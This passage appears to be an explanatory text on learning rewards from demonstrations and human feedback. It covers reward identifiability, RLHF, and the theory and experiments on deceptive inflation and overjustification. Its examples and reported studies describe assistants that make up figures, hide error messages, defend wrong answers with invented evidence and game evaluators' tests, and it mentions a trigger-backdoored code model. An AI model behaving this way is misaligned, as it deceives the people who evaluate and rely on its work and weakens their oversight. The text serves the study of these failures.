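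Ng, Harada and Russell had already described a large family of such changes in 1999, under the name potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is 0 once the task is over. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The analyst's task has three states: unopened, read and submitted. Let Φ be 2 for "read" and 0 for the other two.

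| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Submit after reading | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Submit without reading | 0.5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

Reading first is now worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.9, and submitting unread is still worth 0.5, so the analyst reads first, as before. The same behaviour therefore fits both the original reward, under which the analyst wants to deliver a good summary, and the new one, under which the analyst enjoys reading reports and dislikes handing in the result.

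This works for any potential and any number of states. In the discounted sum of rewards along a path, each γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the next step. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan the expert could choose.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what different kinds of expert leave undetermined about the reward. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy experts reveal their reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which alters the rewards for different outcomes of the same action but keeps their average fixed. An expert who never makes a mistake reveals much less, because mistakes show how strongly she prefers one option to another, provided that the learner knows how she makes them. If the analyst always reads, the learner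 can conclude that she prefers reading, but not by how much. If she reads 88% of the time and the learner knows that β = 5, it can calculate the gap of 0.4.

### When the ambiguity matters

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. An assistant that takes over the analyst's job under the same conditions can therefore maximise either reward in the table, because reading first is the best choice under both.

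The two rewards lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. Suppose the assistant works for an impatient client and γ falls to 0.4. Under the original reward, reading first is worth only 0.4, so the assistant should submit straight away. Under the shaped reward, reading first is worth 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, so it still reads first.

A change in the consequences of an action can do more damage. Suppose the file is broken, so trying to read it leaves the report unopened. If the learner has recorded a reward of 1.8 for the action "read", the assistant maximises its recorded reward by trying to open the broken file forever. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 18, compared with 0.5 for submitting, but it would earn nothing under the true reward.

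The learner could instead attach the 1.8 to the move from "unopened" to "read", so that a failed attempt doesn't earn it. But the file always opened in the demonstrations, so the learner has no evidence about the reward for a failed attempt and could assign that reward any value.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose that opening a file produces a clean copy half the time and a blurry scan half the time, and that the average reward is 1. Rewards of −549 for a clean copy and 551 for a scan also average 1, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. If the share of clean copies rises to 51%, the average under these rewards falls to −10. In general, wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, the learner could assign that action any average reward. Limiting the size of rewards would exclude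 such extreme numbers, but it helps less when the probabilities change more. If every file opens as a clean copy in deployment, rewards of −8 for a clean copy and 10 for a scan are enough to lower the average from 1 to −8.

### Demonstrations in several environments

The same changes that cause trouble after training can help the learner if it sees them during training. If it also watches an analyst with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.4, it will usually see her submit without reading. Someone who loved reading would have read, so the shaped reward no longer fits the observed behaviour.

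Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of experts in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The result applies to two maximum-entropy experts that share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. The environments must also differ so that, roughly, no change to the reward other than adding a constant looks like potential shaping in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this requirement fails. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, the learner can't distinguish it from the original.

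With n states and k actions, the two policies give nk equations for 2n unknown values, so the requirement usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. But this assumes the policies are known exactly. If they are estimated and the environments are almost alike, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. An expert with one step left considers only the immediate reward and the final reward, while an expert with ten steps left also considers the rewards in between. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the final reward, the learner can determine the rest up to a constant by comparing these choices. The expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her actions must be varied enough.

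### The planner and the reward

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into actions. People also make systematic mistakes, and a learner that doesn't know what they are has to infer them together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle both questions:

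1. Behaviour comes from a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever procedure, biased or not, turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees the policy π = p(R) but neither p nor R.
2. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. It could simply ignore the reward and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd, and the opposite of the right explanation is about as simple as the right one.
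4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They give three absurd explanations that fit any policy π. In the first, the person has no preferences and happens to follow π. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π recommends and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the person gets −1 for each of those actions and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

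Each of these programs consists of a description of π plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because a program that specifies a planner and its reward needs only a few more lines to run the planner on the reward and produce π. The absurd explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

The opposite of the right explanation is a more worrying case. Suppose the analyst is fully rational and wants accurate summaries. An analyst who wants inaccurate summaries, but always does the opposite of what would achieve them, would behave the same way. Her rewards are −0.5 for submitting unread and −1 for submitting after reading, and she picks the plan with the lowest total. Reading first totals −0.9, which is lower than −0.5, so she reads. Adding two minus signs to a program for one analyst turns it into a program for the other. An assistant that accepted the second explanation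 and competently pursued the analyst's supposed goal would write the least accurate summaries it could.

Unlike with potential shaping, watching her in more environments doesn't help here, because the two explanations predict the same action in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without assumptions about the planner, Everitt and colleagues' impossibility theorem for corrupted rewards also applies, with the same lower bound on regret.

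The fourth step is a conjecture, supported mainly by how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour has to include the strength of each such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds. But the argument doesn't depend heavily on this step, because even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost exactly as simple.

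The third step assumes a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. One could design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest program, but only if one already knew the right explanation.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People regularly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small number of them into the learner. For example, the assumption that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want would by itself exclude the second analyst.

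Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that behaviour can be enough to infer the reward, given a better theory of what an agent is. She proposes a score for how well a goal explains a policy. The score is higher if the policy is good at achieving the goal, and lower if the goal takes a long description. Suppose an analyst's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. A goal that rewards exactly this policy also takes about 10,000 bits, so it scores about zero. "Make accurate summaries" might take 500 bits and still account for much of what the analyst does. The opposite goal is just as short, but it scores low because the analyst's policy is terrible at achieving it.

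This is a good answer to the absurd explanations, though Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that it brings in a normative assumption. The score counts success at achieving a goal as evidence for that goal, and the observations don't require this. Kosoy takes the assumption from a general definition of agency, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann expect such assumptions to come from human judgements about rationality.

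Kosoy's proposal is also unfinished. She expects a policy to determine its goal more or less exactly only in the limit of extremely capable agents, and people are far from it. If the inferred goal is slightly wrong, the error could cancel out an assistant's gains from pursuing it more competently than the person did. Even for an ideal agent, small changes to rewards that occur only a limited number of times may not affect behaviour. She conjectured that the goal would otherwise be unique, but later added that this is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Her alignment proposal also relies on more than outward behaviour, so it is less vulnerable to the original argument.

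### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

In practice, IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually an optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy one. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model and expect it always to be partly wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false.

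The learner can easily handle random mistakes, but a habit can mislead it. Suppose the analyst wants accurate summaries but is often tired and submits 6 out of 10 reports without reading them. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 5 treats each unread report as evidence that she cares about speed. Ten reports shift the odds towards speed by a factor of about 55, and 100 reports at the same rate shift them by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

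The learner can also be wrong about what the expert was able to do. If the analyst's copy of a report had no appendix but the learner assumes it had one, the learner may conclude that she considers appendices unimportant. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

Skalse and Abate ask how large the error in the reward can become when the behavioural model is only slightly wrong. They compare two rewards using distances that give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret from optimising one when the other is true. Comparing the reward values directly doesn't work, because potential shaping can change every value by thousands without affecting behaviour.

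They find that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error but are highly sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, the analyst's true discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the learner assumes 0.89. One reward that fits her behaviour gives 89.9 for reading, −100 for submitting afterwards and 0.5 for submitting unread. At 0.89, reading first is worth 89.9 − 89 = 0.9, so this reward predicts exactly the choices she makes. At 0.9, reading first is worth 89.9 − 90 = −0.1, so an assistant that uses this reward with the correct discount factor stops reading reports.

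A learner that preferred smaller numbers would not pick this reward. The theorems describe the worst-case error, not the typical error. Skalse and Abate also describe experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of the expert caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. These results are more encouraging than the worst case, but someone still has to find a better model.

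One way to find the behavioural model is to learn it from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an approach that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They consider this promising because it assumes more than simplicity but less than a fixed model of human error. Skalse and Abate are more cautious about learning the model and the reward in separate steps, because an experimental study by Rohin Shah and others (2019) reported significant practical difficulties with it.

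In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that the problem is still worth the effort because IRL could use far more data than methods that depend on human ratings. People produce behaviour all the time without anyone labelling it. That data becomes usable if a roughly accurate model of human mistakes leads to a roughly accurate reward, but Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the model can ruin the reward.

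## Inferring the reward from judgements: reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't do themselves. Hardly anyone could steer every joint of a simulated robot through a backflip, so an agent would have no demonstrations to learn from, but almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers the reward from such judgements. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the learner needs a model of how a person's choices depend on the reward. But in RLHF the developers decide what to ask and the evaluator tries to answer, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the person observed is just doing their own work.

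### The protocol

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this protocol:

1. The agent acts in an environment that gives it no reward, and produces outcomes. For the assistant, an outcome is a finished summary. For a robot, it is a short clip of movement.
2. An evaluator compares pairs of outcomes. She says which one she prefers, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
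3. A training procedure fits a reward model, which gives each outcome a number, so that these numbers predict her choices.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward signal.
5. The improved policy produces new outcomes, the evaluator compares some of those, and the cycle continues.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If summaries A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that the evaluator prefers A is

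P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The preference rate depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 0 gives a rate of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The training procedure then chooses the reward model that makes the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

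loss(r) = −Σ ln P(the choice she made),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 73% of a large number of comparisons. A reward model that puts the difference at 1 has an average loss of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a difference of 0 and 0.66 for a difference of 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one option is much better. The predicted preference rate then never exceeds 95%.

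Unlimited comparisons would reveal the difference in total reward between any two trajectories, and so determine every trajectory's total reward up to an added constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates this result, a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For example, if evaluators prefer an accurate summary to an inaccurate one 88% of the time, the rewards could be 2 and 0 or 102 and 100, but the assistant should write accurate summaries either way. The rewards of individual steps can remain ambiguous, as they do with demonstrations, but this doesn't change which policy is best in that environment.

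### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the protocol on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. The evaluators were contractors who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. They took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task.

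On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated evaluator that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

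The results on Atari were more mixed. After 3,300 simulated comparisons, the agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 comparisons from people, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true reward. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns points, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human evaluators comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

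The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing needed to train an Atari agent would cost about $25.

Collecting new comparisons during training was important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes exploited the difference between the two. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. An evaluator who had watched those rallies could have rated them lower.

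### How developers use it for language models

For language models, the evaluator usually compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Developers start with a language model that can already produce reasonable responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Many developers fit the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, instead of updating it throughout as in the 2017 experiments. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

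*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems whose developers have used such methods. Some comparisons come from members of the public, such as users of the website Chatbot Arena, who enter a prompt, read answers from two models, and say which is better. They may have no way to check the answers, and may be asking because they don't know the answer themselves.

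### When comparisons are as good as rewards

A comparison contains less information than a pair of scores. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this matters surprisingly little under certain assumptions. They place an interface between the evaluator and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The interface stores one reference outcome and the set of all reward functions that fit the evaluator's answers so far.
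2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new outcome, the interface checks how far those functions disagree about its advantage over the reference. If they nearly agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, it requests many comparisons between the new outcome and the reference, and converts the share of wins into a reward. If the new outcome wins 73 times out of 100, for example, its reward is about 1 higher than the reference's.
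4. It then removes the reward functions that don't fit the new answers.

The algorithm needs no more steps in the environment than it would with a visible reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α²g²),

where d measures how varied the candidate reward functions are, and g is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate. This number doesn't depend on how many steps the algorithm takes, so a person doesn't have to judge everything the agent does.

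The remaining quantity, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into preference rates. It matters because evaluators almost always agree about very unequal pairs, so the preference rate is a poor measure of the gap between them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is about 0.2 at a difference of 1 but below 0.007 at a difference of 5. If rewards can differ by 5 instead of 1, the bound on the number of comparisons therefore rises about 875-fold.

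If an evaluator never makes a mistake, the curve that links rewards to her choices has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and her comparisons might not determine the best policy. Suppose the assistant can write a safe summary, or take a gamble that is equally likely to produce an excellent summary with a reward of 1 or a useless one with a reward of 0. The evaluator always ranks the safe summary between the other two, so its reward could be 0.6 or 0.4. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so the safe summary is the better choice if its reward is 0.6 and the worse one if it is 0.4, but her answers are the same in both cases. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can also be impossible to determine if the learner doesn't know the curve.

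Some people's preferences don't fit any reward function. An evaluator might prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner instead of a best policy. This is a policy, possibly random, that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the three preferences are equally strong, it would pick each summary a third of the time.

### What the evaluator's choices depend on

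The reduction works because each judgement is a noisy report of the true reward. The evaluator may choose the worse summary, but she does so less often when the difference is larger, and her mistakes average out over many comparisons if they are independent. A real evaluator who overlooks a wrong figure will probably overlook it again if asked again, so the interface's many comparisons may give no more information than one.

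Systematic errors, such as a preference for fluent but inaccurate summaries, don't average out. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that a method may infer preferences poorly if its evaluators' biases are of an unknown kind.

Evaluators can make such errors even if they know exactly what they want, because they can misjudge what the agent did. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators who watched the video thought it was holding the ball and approved.

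### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse this kind of mistake by separating what happens from what the evaluator sees:

1. The policy produces a trajectory s, and the evaluator sees only an observation o.
2. She forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced o.
3. She compares observations by the total reward she expects under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise.
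4. The training procedure assumes that she saw everything, so it treats her judgement of o as a judgement of s.

If each trajectory always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead the training procedure to learn

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where G is the true total reward and the sum runs over every trajectory s′ that she considers possible after seeing o. The policy therefore maximises the average of G_obs, its apparent reward, instead of the average of G.

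The evaluator overestimates a trajectory when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with one that maximizes the true reward. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the evaluator's average overestimate and has a higher apparent reward. It shows overjustification if it reduces her average underestimate but earns less true reward.

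Their main theorem is that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, while rejecting one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent reward = true reward + overestimate − underestimate.

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent reward than the best policy but a lower true reward. Human evaluators must therefore overestimate its reward more than the best policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, because that method trains the language model directly on the same mistaken comparisons.

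### A summary whose reader cannot check the source

Suppose each report contains one important figure, on a scanned page that is legible 70% of the time. The client sees only the summary. If it gives a figure without evidence, she believes with probability q that the figure is correct.

| What the assistant does | True reward | What the client sees | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct figure | 1 | A figure | 2q − 1 |
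| Makes up a figure | −1 | A figure | 2q − 1 |
| States the correct figure and pastes in the scanned page | 0.7 | A figure with evidence | 0.7 |
| Says that it can't give the figure | 0.2 | An admitted gap | 0.2 |

She cannot tell a stated figure from a made-up one, so both have an apparent reward of q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1. Pasting in the page makes the summary longer, which lowers its true reward to 0.7.

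The best policy is to state the figure when the scan is legible and admit the gap when it isn't, which earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 on average. RLHF instead produces the policy with the highest apparent reward, which depends on how trusting the client is:

| q | If the scan is legible | If it isn't | Apparent reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | States the figure | Makes one up | 0.90 | 0.40 |
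| 0.70 | States it and pastes in the page | Makes one up | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | States it and pastes in the page | Admits the gap | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The trusting client, with q = 0.95, gets deceptive inflation. She values each made-up figure at 0.9 when its true reward is −1. Since the assistant makes one up 30% of the time, her average overestimate is 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57, compared with 0 under the best policy.

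With q = 0.55, the result is overjustification. The client would value an honest figure at only 0.1, so the assistant pastes in the page every time to prove the figure is real. She now judges every summary correctly but would have been better off without the extra pages. With q = 0.70, she gets both failures and the lowest true reward of the three.

No value of q produces the best policy in this example, because the assistant leaves out the page only if the client values a bare figure at 0.7 or more, and admits gaps only if she values one at 0.2 or less. In Lang and colleagues' examples, the right amount of suspicion can be enough to produce the best policy. In one, an agent installs software and can hide the error message if the installation fails. A failure lowers the reward by 5, and hiding the failure takes off a further r. When trying to install the software is worthwhile, RLHF teaches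 the agent to hide failures if the evaluator, on seeing no message, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, she has to think a hidden failure more likely than not for the agent to learn not to hide failures. In simulations, the agent's behaviour changed exactly at the predicted threshold.

The client would also judge correctly, on average, if she knew the assistant's policy. If she knew that it always states a figure and makes one up whenever the scan is illegible, q would be 0.70 and she would value its summaries at 0.4, their true average reward. But the policy changes throughout training, and evaluators have no practical way to track it.

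The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone or to have any idea of what the client believes. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that the definition covers behaviour learned by trial and error. He compares deceptive inflation to a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps dirt under the couch. In overjustification, the child walks through the living room with a broom while his parents are trying to watch television, so that they can see he is cleaning.

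Filan points out that overjustification could sometimes be welcome. Someone who worries that an AI system is misbehaving, or who has to design the next one, might give up some performance for better information. This is a reasonable objection to calling overjustification a failure. In the example, the suspicious client still gets a higher true reward than the trusting one (0.55 against 0.40). The definition treats extra evidence as purely a loss only if the true reward leaves out the evidence's value for oversight.

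### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

If the developers know what the evaluator thought she was judging, they can apply her judgement to that. Approval of the robot hand would then count as approval of grasping the ball, which is what the evaluators thought they saw.

Lang and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated evaluator in two software-installation tasks, each with two settings. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four cases, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. More than one reward fitted the evaluator's choices in the remaining case and in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

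The client's case shows why such ambiguity can remain. Let x be the reward for a correct figure and y the reward for a made-up one, and suppose q = 0.95. Taking the admitted gap's reward of 0.2 as a fixed point, her comparisons reveal only that

0.95x + 0.05y = 0.9.

The true values, x = 1 and y = −1, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0.85 and y = 1.85. An assistant that learned the second pair would make up figures even when it could read the right ones. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is best in the same environment. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some rewards that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's beliefs would.

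Feedback based on a different belief can determine x and y. Suppose some summaries carry a warning that the scan was poor, and the client thinks each figure in those is only 60% likely to be real. She values each of these figures at 0.2, so 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.2. The only solution to both equations is x = 1 and y = −1. She still can't tell whether any particular figure is real, but the developers now know how much she dislikes made-up ones.

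Lang and Forré give a general condition for when this works. They describe each outcome by the features the evaluator cares about, and assume its total reward is the sum of the features' strengths, each multiplied by how much she values that feature. The evaluator may be wrong about how strongly a feature is present. If the combinations of features she believes she has seen can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that can really occur, her feedback determines the total reward of every outcome.

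In one of their examples, an evaluator judges code on four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample has a security flaw that she doesn't notice. Since she never believes she has seen a security flaw, her feedback is consistent with a reward for adding such flaws. If the developers include another sample with a security flaw that she does notice, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the original one.

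Prior knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In another example, the aim is to write stories for a child called Alice. Her scores for four well-chosen stories are enough to work out how much she values rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three scores are enough if the developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

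To use this method, the developers have to know which features the evaluator cares about, how strongly each is present in every outcome, and how strongly she believes it is present in what she sees, which differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But the bound is weaker when her beliefs about different observations are nearly the same. Suppose the client trusts figures from good scans 95% of the time and those from poor scans 94% of the time, so she values them at 0.90 and 0.88. If the developers believe that she trusts the poor scans 95.5% of the time, they calculate a value of x = 0.7 for real figures and y = 4.7 for made-up ones, and train the assistant to make figures up.

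Lang and Forré address this difficulty with a covering model, which must be flexible enough to represent every combination of reward and feedback that the correct description of the evaluator's beliefs could produce. It doesn't have to describe those beliefs exactly. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the developers can infer the right reward without knowing which features the evaluator uses. However, the flexibility may increase ambiguity, because a more general model can fit the same feedback in more ways.

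They propose building covering models from large pretrained AI models, whose internal representations may already include the concepts people use. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, gives some reason for hope. But the paper is theoretical, and the proposal depends on an AI model representing both what happened and what a person would mistakenly believe happened.

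### An experiment with misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They had people judge the models' answers before and after training and compared those judgements with the correct answers. They didn't instruct the models to deceive anyone or design the reward to encourage deception.

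One task used questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (units of text). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could look at the passage, but had far too little time to read it all. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

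For the passage questions, the researchers used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena comparisons and a specialised one based on how people with no time limit judged arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

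| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the specialised reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators also became more confident in these mistaken judgements.

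The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. This fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, except that the definition also requires a comparison with an optimal policy, which nobody has for these tasks. The programming models wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

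The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can have this effect without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence about how often it happens in deployed systems. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The short time limits made mistakes more likely, and the programming reward left out most of what the full tests checked. But the general reward model came from a widely used source of preferences, and evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

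### Helping the evaluator

The programming evaluators could already run the code, which helped. This wasn't enough, because the training reward was based on tests like the few simple ones they tended to write. When an evaluator always performs a check in the same way, the policy learns to pass that check.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its output is wrong. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when its prompt contained a trigger. On the models trained with ordinary RLHF, it did no better than chance. That a method detects deliberately planted deception is therefore poor evidence that it will catch errors that training has accidentally made more convincing.

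Another option is to have someone check a sample of the work thoroughly. Lang and colleagues mention research on combining judgements based on full information, which are harder to obtain, with easier ones based on partial information. With q = 0.95, the client prefers a made-up figure to an admitted gap about 67% of the time, while someone with the same preferences who has checked the source does so about 23% of the time. If the developers simply pool these comparisons, checkers have to make about 39% of them for the admitted gap to be preferred overall. If the developers record which comparisons come from checkers and give those priority, far fewer may be enough. The reward model also needs access to the scanned page, or it can't distinguish made-up figures from real ones any better than the client can.

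Other proposals use AI systems to help the evaluator. In AI-assisted critique, a model points out possible mistakes in the summary. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators heard only one side, from a model that training had made more persuasive. An opposing model could quote the page that contradicts a figure, so the evaluator would only have to read one page instead of 400. But if the page is illegible or the evaluator can't understand it, she has to decide which model sounds more convincing.

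The evaluator could also ask the assistant whether it read the figure or made it up. An honest answer would be valuable, but under RLHF she would judge that answer too by what she can see. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of finding out what a model knows, and not just what an evaluator would approve of. Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. With a solution, developers would not need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but they would have to understand the AI model's beliefs and translate them into terms that people use.

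## What happens when an estimated reward is optimised

Suppose the developers fit a reward model to evaluators' comparisons of summaries, and it correctly predicts most new comparisons. They then use it as the reward signal for training the assistant. This is a much harder test because the new comparisons involved the same sort of summaries as the old ones, whereas training moves the assistant's policy towards whichever summaries score highest. A summary can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimisation therefore leads the policy to produce more overrated summaries.

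A reward model is a proxy reward, which is a measurable or learned stand-in for the true reward. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall.

### Picking the best of many drafts

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n drafts, the reward model scores them, and the assistant submits the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of ordinary drafts follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compare two reward models:

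- The noisy model adds a random error to every score. The errors follow the same bell curve as the quality.
- The nearly perfect model scores 999 drafts in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining draft contains an impressive invented table. Its true reward is −5, but the model gives it 10.

| Drafts | Noisy model: winner's score | Noisy model: true reward | Nearly perfect model: winner's score | Nearly perfect model: true reward |
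|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

With the noisy model, half of the winner's score is luck, so the score is always twice what the client gets. But the true reward keeps rising, because a very high score still usually needs a good draft.

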